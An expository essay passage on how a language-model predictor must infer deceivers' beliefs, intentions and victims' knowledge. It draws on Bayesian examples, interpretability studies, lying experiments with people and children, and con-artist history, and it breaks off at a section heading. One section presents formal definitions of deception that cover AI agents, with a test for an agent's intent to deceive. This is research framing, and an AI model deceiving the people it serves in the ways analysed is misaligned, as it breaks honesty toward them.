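To infer a motive, a listener has to consider what a speaker wants people to believe as well as whether it is true. *Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) describes a patient who arrives at an emergency department with a headache, says he is allergic to Tylenol, and adds that Vicodin helped last time. Vicodin contains the same painkiller as Tylenol, plus a narcotic. In the paper's model, a naive physician accepts each statement as fact and forms contradictory beliefs about whether Vicodin suits the patient. A sceptical physician records each statement as something the patient wants the physician to believe, and can then decide separately whether to trust it.

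Keeping a separate model of every mind could take a lot of computing resources. Isaac and Bridewell reduce this by letting each model of another person inherit the modeller's own beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise, so only the differences need storing. They propose a way to represent these states but leave the full inference procedure to later work.

### From hidden states to a forecast

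Let *x* be the text so far, *w* the next words, and *h* one complete setting of the hidden states, such as "the gearbox is faulty, she knows it, she wants the full price, he trusts her, and she thinks he does". The probability of the next words is then

P(w | x) = Σₕ P(w | h, x) × P(h | x)

For each setting, the predictor takes the probability that the text would continue with *w* if that setting held, multiplies it by the probability of the setting given the text so far, and adds up the results. After the words appear, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each setting:

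P(h | x, w) = P(w | h, x) × P(h | x) / P(w | x)

The earlier calculation about the manufacturer's changed part used the same formula with only two settings, a deceiver and an honest seller. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any list of hidden states, even a useless one. It gives the best forecast but does not determine how a predictor must reach it.

### The car sale in numbers

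All the numbers in this example are invented. A seller, who is either honest or dishonest, knows whether her car's gearbox is sound or faulty. The four combinations start out equally likely. When the buyer asks about the gearbox, an honest seller with a faulty one admits the fault. In the other three cases, the seller says "It's fine." The buyer then asks whether his own mechanic can check the car. A seller who has said "It's fine" agrees with probability 0.9 if the gearbox is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty.

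| Case | Probability at the start | After "It's fine" | Probability of agreeing to a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, sound | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Honest, faulty | 1/4 | 0 | – |
| Dishonest, sound | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Dishonest, faulty | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.2 |

The predictor should therefore put the probability that she will agree at (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3, or 2/3. If she refuses, the probability of a fault rises from 1/3 to 0.8, and if she agrees, it falls to 0.1.

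Now suppose that the text opened with the garage's report on the failing gearbox. Only the dishonest seller of a faulty car fits both the report and "It's fine", so the right forecast is 0.2. A predictor that has lost track of the report and stays at 2/3 pays an average penalty of

0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.667) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.333) ≈ 0.66 bits

on top of the loss that even the best predictor would have. A predictor that takes the seller at her word forecasts 0.9 and pays 1.97 extra bits. Believing her costs about three times as much as being unsure, because she refuses in four texts out of five and the trusting predictor gave a refusal a probability of only 0.1.

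"It's fine" also links the two hidden states. Before the seller said it, her honesty had no bearing on the gearbox, but now, if she is honest, the gearbox must be sound. Suppose the narrator then remarks that the seller has never told a lie. The forecast for the mechanic should rise to 0.9. A predictor that had stored "honest, 1/3" and "sound, 2/3" as separate numbers would have lost the link and would stay at 2/3, which makes its expected loss 0.22 bits higher.

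*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for tracking the parts of a situation separately without losing information. The parts must be conditionally independent, meaning roughly that each observation updates the probabilities for each part without creating a link between them. Otherwise, tracking them separately discards information that would have improved the forecast.

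### Adding the buyer's mind

So far the seller's answers have depended only on the car and her honesty. Suppose she is also hiding the oil leak, and the buyer asks whether the car has ever given her trouble. She says "Never had a problem" with probability 0.8 if she thinks he hasn't seen the leak, and with probability 0.1 if she thinks he has and could catch her lying.

If the two cases are equally common, a predictor that doesn't track what she thinks the buyer has seen will always forecast 0.45, with an average loss of 0.99 bits. A predictor that can infer this from each text has an average loss of 0.60 bits, about 0.4 bits lower.

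Using the wrong person's belief is worse. Suppose the buyer noticed the leak over the fence before he rang the bell, and the seller doesn't know this. The right forecast for her line is still 0.8. A predictor that reasons from what the buyer has seen forecasts 0.1, which adds 1.97 bits to its expected log loss. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about Sam's ball.

The opposite mistake is to forecast the buyer's reply from what the seller thinks he knows. If he has seen the leak, he asks about oil with probability 0.7, and if he hasn't, with probability 0.05. When he has seen it but she thinks he hasn't, a predictor making this mistake will forecast 0.05 instead of 0.7 and lose 2.17 bits on average. When she is right about what he knows, neither mistake makes the forecast worse. How much a predictor gains overall from tracking both what he knows and what she thinks he knows depends on how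 often the two differ and on how people actually choose their lies, which takes experiments to find out.

### Which distinctions a predictor can drop

A predictor needs to distinguish two possibilities only if they lead to different probabilities for something later in the text. In the example of the secretly replaced gearbox, everything the seller says follows from her belief that the gearbox is failing. Its real condition therefore has no effect on a story that ends with the sale, but it affects whether the buyer gets home if the story follows his drive. Since the predictor usually can't determine where a text will end, it has reason to track the real condition for as long as it might matter.

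"Later in the text" can mean well after the next word. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the next digit is random and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 1 followed by 0 doesn't know where in the cycle the process is. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next digit, but their forecasts for later digits differ. To predict optimally, a predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for the future as a whole, even if they imply the same probabilities for the next step.

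The gearbox fault is often like this, since it may make no difference to the seller's words until the buyer mentions a mechanic.

Isaac and Bridewell similarly advise listeners to infer only as much about a deceiver as the next action requires. An emergency physician may need to know only that a patient is lying to get Vicodin. A general practitioner may also need to know the motive, because a patient who plans to sell the pills should be sent away and an addicted one should be offered treatment. Someone predicting a transcript of either consultation needs as much detail as the doctor does.

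### Defining beliefs and intentions by what they change

If hidden states matter to a predictor only through their effects, perhaps beliefs and intentions can be defined by their effects as well. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, do this in a way that also covers AI systems, without having to decide whether those systems have a theory of mind. A structural causal game is a diagram showing which variables in a game affect which others, and what each player observes before deciding. In outline, their definitions are these:

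- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting as it did. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have acted differently.
- One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the first agent does not believe it.

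The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this action and decides whether to attack, which benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

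When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, just as it would if it knew the signaller was strong. The target would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak, so by the first definition it has a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a similar test for intention, which the signaller passes because it would switch to the honest policy and retreat when weak if the target were certain not to attack.

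The definitions exclude two kinds of innocent error. A submarine that honestly reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel doesn't deceive the submarine that mishears it. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in because he wrongly thinks it was in doesn't deceive anyone either.

The test for intention is useful with texts. To judge why the seller said "It's fine", a predictor can estimate whether she would still have said it if the buyer had already been certain to pay. But the definition of deception requires less than a second-order intention, because its first condition mentions only the victim's decision. Ashley's dog seems to satisfy it, even if the dog had learned only that scratching at the door gets Ashley out of the chair.

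Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. In the war game, a strong signaller that defends doesn't count as believing itself strong, because it would have defended even if it were weak. That sounds odd as an account of belief, but it suits a predictor, because at this equilibrium the signaller's move can be forecast perfectly without knowing its strength.

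### Having the information without a list of beliefs

A good forecast depends on the information in the five hidden states, but a predictor doesn't have to store it under those headings or as anything like a list of beliefs. The predictor could be a table that pairs every possible preceding text with the right probabilities for the next word. If every conversation it had to predict had occurred often enough in its training data, the table would forecast as well as any predictor could, and nothing in it would correspond to the seller's opinion of the buyer.

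The table fails when a conversation is new, and most conversations soon differ from every one in the table. If each of twenty turns can go two ways, there are more than a million possible conversations, and the table needs an entry for each. But five hidden states with two values each have only 32 combinations. A predictor that has learned how sellers behave under each combination can forecast a conversation it has never seen, as long as it can work out which combinations are likely.

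Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this kind of generalisation in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 small transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The training data consisted of groups of three symbols in random order, one standing for a cause and two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three separate alphabets the symbols came from. For one alphabet, they did not train the networks to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

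A table would have no entry for that case. Measured against the exact Bayesian answer, the networks' error there was about ten times their overall error, but still far below that of a random baseline. They had learned which symbols played the same role in different alphabets and could combine the evidence in the same way. Similarly, a predictor trained on accounts of many dishonest car sales might be able to handle its first dishonest boat sale, though people are much less regular than these symbols.

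### Hidden states inside language models

Nobody labels the beliefs and motives in a language model's training text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early argument that models infer some of them anyway. People wrote most of that text, and although they contradict one another, a single document usually comes from someone with fairly consistent beliefs and goals. Working out what kind of person is writing therefore helps a model to predict the rest. Andreas describes the writing of a text in three steps:

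1. (B, D) ~ p_agent: a writer comes from some population, with beliefs B and desires D.
2. I ~ p_intention(· | B, D): the writer forms an intention to communicate something.
3. U ~ p_utterance(· | I): the writer puts the intention into words.

The model receives only the words, U. The scheme can represent lies, because two sellers with the same belief but different desires can form different intentions. But it has no symbol for the buyer, so B has to include what the seller thinks about him.

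As a demonstration, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they conflicted. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

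None of those authors lies, so the network in that experiment inferred beliefs from sincere text. Andreas also discusses some evidence about goals, from a study that gave models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful professor, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Andreas describes what models infer about writers as approximate and partial.

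Other researchers have looked inside networks for the probabilities P(h | x) themselves. They often use hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step, because they can calculate exactly what an ideal observer of the symbols would believe. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such symbols and used linear regression to recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. In one process, many different belief states gave the same forecast for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently.

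Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the same process perfectly but doesn't represent the probabilities in that linear form. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear form, though training tends to produce it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that trained transformers compute such probabilities through a partial version of Bayesian updating, adapted to processing many positions in parallel.

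The 2026 studies move closer to ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, and the models had to work out each process from the string alone. A rule using only the last few letters could have predicted about as well, so the models' accuracy did not show that they were tracking hidden states. But linear regression could recover the ideal observer's probabilities well from the models' activations, and for most of the processes the activations held more information than the short-memory rule would need. When Balcells and colleagues replaced those probabilities with different ones, the models' forecasts shifted to match. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not hold for others.

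Letter strings are still very different from stories. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching the direction by a random rule. A smaller model trained on the documents learned to track the active direction. A linear readout of the smaller model's activations identified that direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the rule and the first model's probabilities.

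In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the model Gemma-2-9B for similar structure while it read ordinary web text. Five of 13 candidate groups of features passed at least one test for encoding a mixture of possibilities, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The best-supported group seemed to concern whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

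A predictor of deception has to track at least two people at once. In 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues found that transformers tend to represent the parts of a process separately when those parts are independent. Early in training, they do this even when the parts are linked and separating them makes the forecasts worse. If language models share this tendency, they might be slow to learn links like the one between a speaker's honesty and the gearbox's condition once the speaker has said "It's fine."

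In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the output of simple automata that respond to each other. The transformers kept separate probabilities about the internal state of each automaton, and changing the probabilities for one altered the forecasts in almost exact agreement with Bayesian calculation. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one automaton's output, the uncertainties about the two became entangled. An ideal observer then needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight to represent them, and the trained transformers also used more dimensions. A story that reports only one side of a telephone call might make a predictor's task harder in the same way.

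These automata have internal states, but none holds a belief about what another believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) comes closer to the car sale. It reports that simple classifiers could read both a protagonist's belief and an all-knowing observer's belief from the activations of two language models with about seven billion parameters each. The models' representations were biased toward the observer's belief, which matches the facts. A predictor with that bias would be most likely to err when a victim believes something false.

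## Predicting which lie will be told: experiments with people

The invented numbers for the car sale were based on the assumption that the seller chooses her words according to what she thinks the buyer has seen. Real liars might instead tell whatever lie seems reasonable to themselves, in which case working out what the victim believes would not help a predictor.

There are some reasons to expect this. Lying already takes more effort than telling the truth, and reasoning about another mind adds to the effort. Victims are also easy to fool. In experiments, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Liars often know so little about a victim's particular beliefs that their own beliefs may be the best guide they have.

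### A model of the liar and the lie detector

Suppose a man wants to exaggerate his height on a dating site, an example from Oey, Schachner and Vul (2019), in *Designing good deception*. A bigger exaggeration attracts more interest if people believe it, but fewer people will. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, turn this trade-off into a game. A sender secretly draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones. If *k* of them are red, the sender can report *k* or any other number, and the report is called *k\**. The receiver either accepts the report or challenges it as a lie. When the sender wants red marbles, the points are as follows:

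| | The report is true | The report is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver accepts | Sender *k\**, receiver 10 − *k\** | Sender *k\**, receiver 10 − *k\** |
| Receiver challenges | Sender *k\**, receiver 10 − *k\** − 5 | Sender −5, receiver 5 |

The sender works out what each possible report is worth by averaging over the receiver's two responses, written *a*:

EV_S(k\* | k) ∝ Σₐ U_S(k\*; a, k) × P_R(a | k\*)

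U_S is what the sender gets from a response, measured as the sender's points minus the receiver's because players try to win by as many points as possible. P_R is the probability that the receiver responds that way to the report. Suppose a sender has drawn four red marbles, and receivers challenge reports of four, seven and ten at invented rates of 10%, 20% and 70%. Telling the truth is then worth −1.5, reporting seven 1.2, and reporting ten −4. If receivers challenged sevens 60% of the time, reporting seven would be worth −4.4, and the sender would do better with a smaller lie or the truth.

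The receiver doesn't know *k*, so the receiver's calculation averages over the numbers the sender may have drawn:

EV_R(a | k\*) ∝ Σₖ U_R(a; k\*, k) × P_S(k\* | k) × P(k)

P(k) is the probability of drawing *k* red marbles from the box, and P_S is the probability that a sender who drew *k* would report *k\**. P(k) depends heavily on the contents of the box. A sender draws exactly seven red marbles about 20% of the time if the box is 80% red, about 12% if it is half red, and less than 0.1% if it is 20% red, so almost any report of seven from that last box is a lie.

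Neither player always picks the best option. In the 2019 paper, the probability that a player picks a given option is P(option) = exp(α × EV(option)) / Σ exp(α × EV), where EV is expected value and the sum runs over all the options. Players are more likely to pick better options, and a larger α makes them pick the best one more consistently.

The sender's equation includes the receiver's behaviour, and the receiver's equation includes the sender's, so each calculation depends on the result of the other. When two people are cooperating, repeatedly substituting one equation into the other converges on an answer. In a contest, it can cycle without converging. If receivers challenge every eight, senders switch to seven, but once receivers start challenging sevens instead, eight is safe again.

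Oey and colleagues stop the regress with a method that the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues published in 2004. A zero-step receiver challenges at random. A one-step receiver assumes that the sender expects random challenges, and so on. The sender gives each depth a weight, averages the receivers' behaviour across depths, and chooses a report that does well against that average. The weights follow a Poisson distribution, P(n) = τⁿe^(−τ)/n!, where τ is the average number of steps. Studies of other games estimate τ at about 1.5, which gives zero steps a weight of 22%, one step 33%, two steps 25%, three steps 13% and everything deeper 7%. The calculation can therefore ignore very deep reasoners, and the averaging reduces the effect of loops in the reasoning. Researchers usually set τ to fit people's behaviour, without checking separately how deeply anyone reasons.

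### Rival explanations of the size of a lie

People avoid large lies even when nobody can catch them. Some psychologists explain this by people's wish to see themselves as honest, which a small lie threatens less. In the marble game, a sender with this fixed aversion would add a little to the true number whatever the receiver believed. In another version of this account, some people never lie and others always add a little.

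In another rival account, the sender still wants points but does not consider what the receiver thinks. The sender assumes that the receiver challenges at random, so a report of ten is no riskier than a report of six, and a sender who lies should always say ten.

All of these rivals predict that what is in the box does not affect the size of a lie. Oey and colleagues tested this with 212 students, who each played 100 rounds, taking turns as sender and receiver, against a computer program that they believed was a person. Some students saw boxes that were 20% red, others 50% or 80%. The sender wanted red marbles in half of the groups and blue in the other half. The table gives the average false report by senders who had drawn five red marbles, and the report that receivers accepted most readily.

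| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, sender wants red | Average lie, sender wants blue | Report most readily accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 5.82 |

People's lies varied with the proportion of red in the box, as the recursive model predicts but its rivals do not. People also lied more often when the true number was bad for them. Receivers considered both what the sender stood to gain and what was probable. When the box was half red, they most readily accepted a report of 3.61 if the sender wanted red and 6.64 if the sender wanted blue.

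The figure of 4.80 is odd, because a sender who has drawn five red marbles and wants red ones loses points by reporting fewer. The experimenters counted every false report as a lie, so some of these lies must have been slips or misjudgements. A more serious problem is that both players saw the same box, so a sender could have chosen a believable number by judging what seemed likely from their own view, without thinking about the receiver.

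### Separating the liar's belief from the victim's

In Oey and Vul's (2021) *Lies are crafted to the audience*, the receiver saw only some of the marbles, through a window in the box, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. The whole box and the visible part could each be 20%, 50% or 80% red, which made nine combinations. In one combination, the sender drew from a box with few red marbles while the receiver saw mostly red ones, so a report of eight was probably false but would look normal to the receiver.

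Oey and Vul recruited 291 students and excluded 33 who failed too many attention checks. The others played 100 rounds against a computer. They switched roles each round, and a new combination came up at random. The points were the same as in the table above. After four practice rounds, players saw only the running scores, and only every fifth round, so they had little chance to discover by trial and error which lies worked.

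Participants lied on 40% of their turns as sender. The size of their lies depended far more on the receiver's view of the box than on their own. The receiver's view explained an estimated 11.9% of the variation in lie size, and the sender's view explained 0.3%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, so a predictor given the receiver's beliefs should still spread its probability over several lies.

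Senders lied more often when the receiver had seen more red marbles and could be expected to believe a high number. The sender's own view of the box had an even larger effect, presumably because the contents of the whole box determined what they drew. A predictor therefore needs to know what the deceiver privately knows to forecast whether they will lie, and what the victim believes to forecast which lie they will tell.

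The senders' own knowledge influenced their estimates of what the receiver believed. When Oey and Vul asked senders how red the box looked to the receiver, their answers changed with the window, as they should have, but also with the rest of the box, which the receiver couldn't see. This is a mild form of the three-year-olds' mistake about Sam's ball, and a predictor can allow for it. When a deceiver knows much more than the victim, the lie may suit someone who knows slightly more than the victim does.

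The setting probably encouraged strategic lying. The stakes were low, nobody had a reputation to lose, and taking turns as receiver may have reminded the students how a lie looks to the person receiving it. The results are also averages, which can fit a model even if many individuals don't.

### Lying without knowing what the victim knows

In the marble game, the sender could see everything the receiver saw, but liars usually can't see everything the other person sees. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke (2024), in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, give the example of someone who forgot to buy their partner's favourite soda. They could say that the shop had run out, unless their partner had been there that day.

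In the experiment, each participant ran an oil company that wanted to build a pipeline through a park where protected bears might live. The company and a government surveyor inspected one third of the park together, and each inspected another third alone. The company then reported how many dens it had found in its own third. To win, it had to keep the total for the park below two and avoid being caught in a lie. Bears sometimes leave tracks, which can turn up anywhere in the park, so a track shows that the park has a den but not where.

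Suppose there is a track in the shared third and a den in the company's own. If the surveyor has found no den, a report of zero is obviously false, because something must have made the track. If the surveyor has found one, the same report is believable. In that case an honest report of one would lose the game, because it would bring the total to two. The model of Tan and colleagues averages over the possibilities:

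EV(report) = Σₛ EV(report | s) × P(s | what the company has seen)

Here *s* is what the surveyor found alone. In this case, the deceiver sums over hidden states in the same way a predictor does.

Tan and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one in which the company considers only the knowledge it shares with the surveyor. Across 32 maps and 100 participants, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with people's choices, and the simpler model's had 0.87. The difference is small, but the full model also fitted 80 of the 100 participants better. The models' predictions differed most clearly when the shared third had no den and the company's third had one. The simpler model predicted that participants would report the den honestly, because one den is allowed. Participants often reported zero, as expected if they were worried about a den that only the surveyor had seen.

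Both models had to include a penalty term for lying. In the better model, people preferred a lie to the truth only if it raised the chance of winning by at least 34 percentage points. Without the penalty, the correlation fell to 0.80. On six maps where the company had already lost, most participants told the truth even though they had nothing to gain from it. But people who had found two dens were no more willing to report one than zero, so they seemed to dislike lying itself rather than large lies in particular. The aversion account is therefore partly right, because aversion helps to predict whether someone lies, though not how big the lie is. Tan and colleagues add that the penalty may reflect mental effort as much as morals.

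The experiment leaves open whether participants used theory of mind. The surveyor never had a false belief, so participants could have reasoned about what was in the hidden third of the park without representing the surveyor's mind. They also did not lie more when there were more tracks, although the model predicted that they would.

### Planting misleading evidence

A deceiver can also mislead without speaking, by leaving false clues. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to draw a route through an apartment for someone fetching a snack from the fridge. Half drew the route for an ordinary trip. The other half drew it for someone stealing a roommate's snack, knowing that the thief would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back and that the crumbs could make either the thief or another resident look guilty.

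In the model, a thief chooses the route *p* with the lowest cost:

C(p) = w × length(p) + (1 − w) × accusation(p)

The last term is the probability that a naive detective, who expects everyone to take the shortest route, will accuse the thief. The weight *w* sets how much the thief cares about a short walk compared with escaping blame.

On the way to the fridge, when they had no crumbs to drop, thieves walked no further than people who were just hungry. On the way back, they walked about two tiles further, because they were planning around what a detective would later infer from the crumbs. The model predicted a detour about twice as long, so assuming perfect planning would have overestimated how far people would walk to mislead a detective.

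Another 100 people played the detective. Those who knew that the culprit might be planting evidence were less sure whom to accuse. But a simple rule using the distances between the residents, the fridge and the crumbs matched their answers better than the model in which detectives reason about a cunning thief. Teo and colleagues conclude that people plan deceptions well but may struggle to reason about other people's. If so, predicting a deceiver's actions requires a model of the victim, but a simpler model may be enough to predict the victim's response.

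### Learning to lie

Adults can already reason about other people's beliefs, so experiments with them don't show what happens without that ability. Young children provide a comparison. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task, which most three-year-olds fail. The story about Sam's ball comes from this kind of test. Because some later experiments found that three-year-olds could succeed under easier conditions, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined the results of 178 studies.

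Children of the same age are bad at strategic lying. Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) describes a game in which a character called Mean Monkey takes whichever sticker the child says they want. Younger children repeatedly name their real favourite and lose it.

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether one inability causes the other by trying to teach children theory of mind. The researchers first had children play a game in which the child hides a candy under one of two cups and an experimenter asks where it is. The experimenter always picks the cup the child points to, so the child can win the candy only by lying. The researchers chose 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth in all ten rounds. One group's training concerned beliefs and the other's did not. In the training on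 beliefs, a child might discover that a pencil box held something other than pencils and then say what another person would expect to find in it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

After six sessions, the children trained on beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the others in fewer than two. The difference lasted for more than a month. Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, this is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between theory of mind and lying. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) reports a weak correlation of 0.23 across 81 studies and 7,826 children, so differences in theory of mind account for only about 5% of the differences in lying.

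Training can lead children to lie, but they also learn to lie without it. Researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2017) had children play a similar game for ten days. Most discovered how to deceive just by playing, and those with better theory of mind did so sooner. A child who has lost candy repeatedly could learn that pointing at the empty cup wins, much as Ashley's dog could have learned that scratching at the door empties the chair.

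It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people can want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know it, went on to lie more. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. This makes sense in the game with the cups, because a child can start lying once they realise that the experimenter didn't see where the candy went.

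With two cups, there is also only one possible lie. People have more choice in everyday life, and children's range of lies grows with age. Nautilus' *Babies learn the art of deception before their first birthday* describes research by the psychologist Hoicka, which found that two-year-olds mostly hide things, pretend not to hear or shake their heads when asked if they ate the chocolate. After three, they begin to exaggerate and invent, and may say that a ghost ate it. A child who says this is trying to give the parent a false belief but has misjudged what a parent will believe, so a predictor that expected the most convincing lie would do badly on a story about a four-year-old.

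### How many steps people take

Deceivers may think about what the victim thinks about them, and so on, but people carry this reasoning only a few steps. Oey and colleagues conclude that players in the marble game reason at least two steps deep, because senders consider receivers' beliefs and receivers consider senders' goals. Their data don't establish a maximum depth.

Other games do suggest one. In a "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and continuing indefinitely leads to zero. *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) reports that most people playing once pick between 20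 and 35, which fits one or two steps of this reasoning. A predictor that assumed perfect reasoning would put nearly all its probability on zero, so its log loss would be very high.

In earlier tests with stories, people seemed to reason much more deeply about minds, with most adults managing four or five steps. Wilson and colleagues argue that many of the questions were too easy to get right by accident. The answer to one nine-step question was "false", but so was the answer to 14 of the 16 shorter questions made by cutting steps from either end, so someone who followed only part of the chain would usually still answer correctly.

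The researchers wrote new stories in which the characters disagree more. In one, a child's drawing moves from place to place while different members of the family are watching, and the reader has to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. That is five steps, or sixth order on Dennett's count, which includes the reader's own belief. Participants could reread the story as they answered. They got 80% of the older five-step questions right but only 17% of the new ones. Guessing among the seven answers would give 14%.

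In a second experiment, a new group scored 15%. Another group scored 45% after the researchers offered a £10 bonus, encouraged them to take their time, and asked easier questions of one to four steps before the hard one. Even with this help, only the questions with one or two steps had a majority of correct answers in both stories. The new stories had more characters than the old ones, which may explain some of the difficulty, but people have to keep track of characters in real conversations too.

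Each step is so demanding because it multiplies the number of possibilities. With two people and two hiding places, there are four possible beliefs at the first step, and the number doubles with every further step, reaching 64 at the fifth. With more people, it grows faster.

Two steps of reasoning are enough for most of the lies described so far, including the car seller's attempt to seem frank. Pavel's double bluff about Pinsk takes three if he works it out from scratch, because he has to think about what Trofim thinks Pavel wants Trofim to believe. But after the two have lied to each other for years, Pavel may already know that Trofim assumes the opposite of whatever Pavel says. Similarly, in repeated beauty contests, people's picks move towards zero without anyone having to reason many steps at once, because each round's result becomes the starting point for the next.

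A predictor of human text therefore has to represent deceivers who usually reason one or two steps, while allowing for other depths. Nobody has established that the average of 1.5 steps from other games holds for lying, but if it does, modeling up to three steps would cover about 93% of deceivers. Assuming that everyone reasons as deeply as possible would make the forecasts worse, because many people would tell a simpler lie than the one predicted.

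Written fiction may nest beliefs more deeply than conversation does, since a novelist can spend months on a plot and keep notes on who knows what. Wilson and colleagues suspect that skilled writers help readers follow such plots by introducing the beliefs one at a time, as the easier questions did in their experiment. A predictor reading the novel from the beginning can likewise work out each new belief from the earlier ones.

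## Continuing a con artist's dialogue

In the marble game and the pipeline game, people told one lie and the round ended. A con artist has to keep up a false story for hours or months, fit it to whatever the victim says, and win the victim's trust before asking for money. Predicting the dialogue requires a running record of what each person has heard. It also requires some idea of where the story is going, because an early line may have a purpose that becomes clear only much later.

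A speaker's purpose is harder to see when several steps separate it from what they say. In *Intent to Deceive*, Taylor (1984) planned a computer program that would invent deceptions. In one example, John wants to watch a different television programme from the one his sister Mary wants. He mentions that he saw several girls going to a theatre where Robert Redford is appearing, Mary rushes out, and John gets the television. According to Taylor, the extra steps between the theatre and the television obscure what John wants. A predictor that saw only the remark about Redford would, like Mary, have trouble inferring that John wants the television.

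### The stages of a con

In *The Big Con*, Maurer (1940) divides a large con into ten steps, which he learned from American con men while studying their slang. The con men find a well-off victim, win his confidence and steer him to a partner, who shows him a way to make a lot of money dishonestly. They let him make a substantial profit, work out how much he can invest, and send him home to fetch it. They then take the money in a fake gambling club or broker's office, get him out of the way quietly, and make sure the authorities do nothing.

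Someone who knew only that the con artists wanted the victim's money would not expect them to give him any. The early profit makes sense once the predictor considers what the victim will believe after receiving it.

The victim usually thinks he is cheating someone else. In one con from around 1900, a man posing as a millionaire's disgruntled secretary tells the victim that the millionaire's boxer has agreed to lose on purpose. The victim bets heavily on the other boxer, who collapses in the sixth round with blood spurting from his mouth. A fake doctor pronounces him dead. The millionaire collects the bets, and everyone hurries out of town to avoid arrest. The victim knew the fight was a fraud, but he thought the millionaire was the one being cheated.

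The sociologist Erving Goffman argues in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) that a "mark", the con artists' word for a victim, loses more than money. By joining the scheme, he has committed himself to the idea that he is shrewd, and now he has to face that he was easy to fool. One of the con artists may therefore stay behind to console him, so that he goes home quietly instead of going to the police. A predictor built on the assumption that the con artists wanted only the money would predict that all of them would disappear as soon as they had it.

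### The fiddle game

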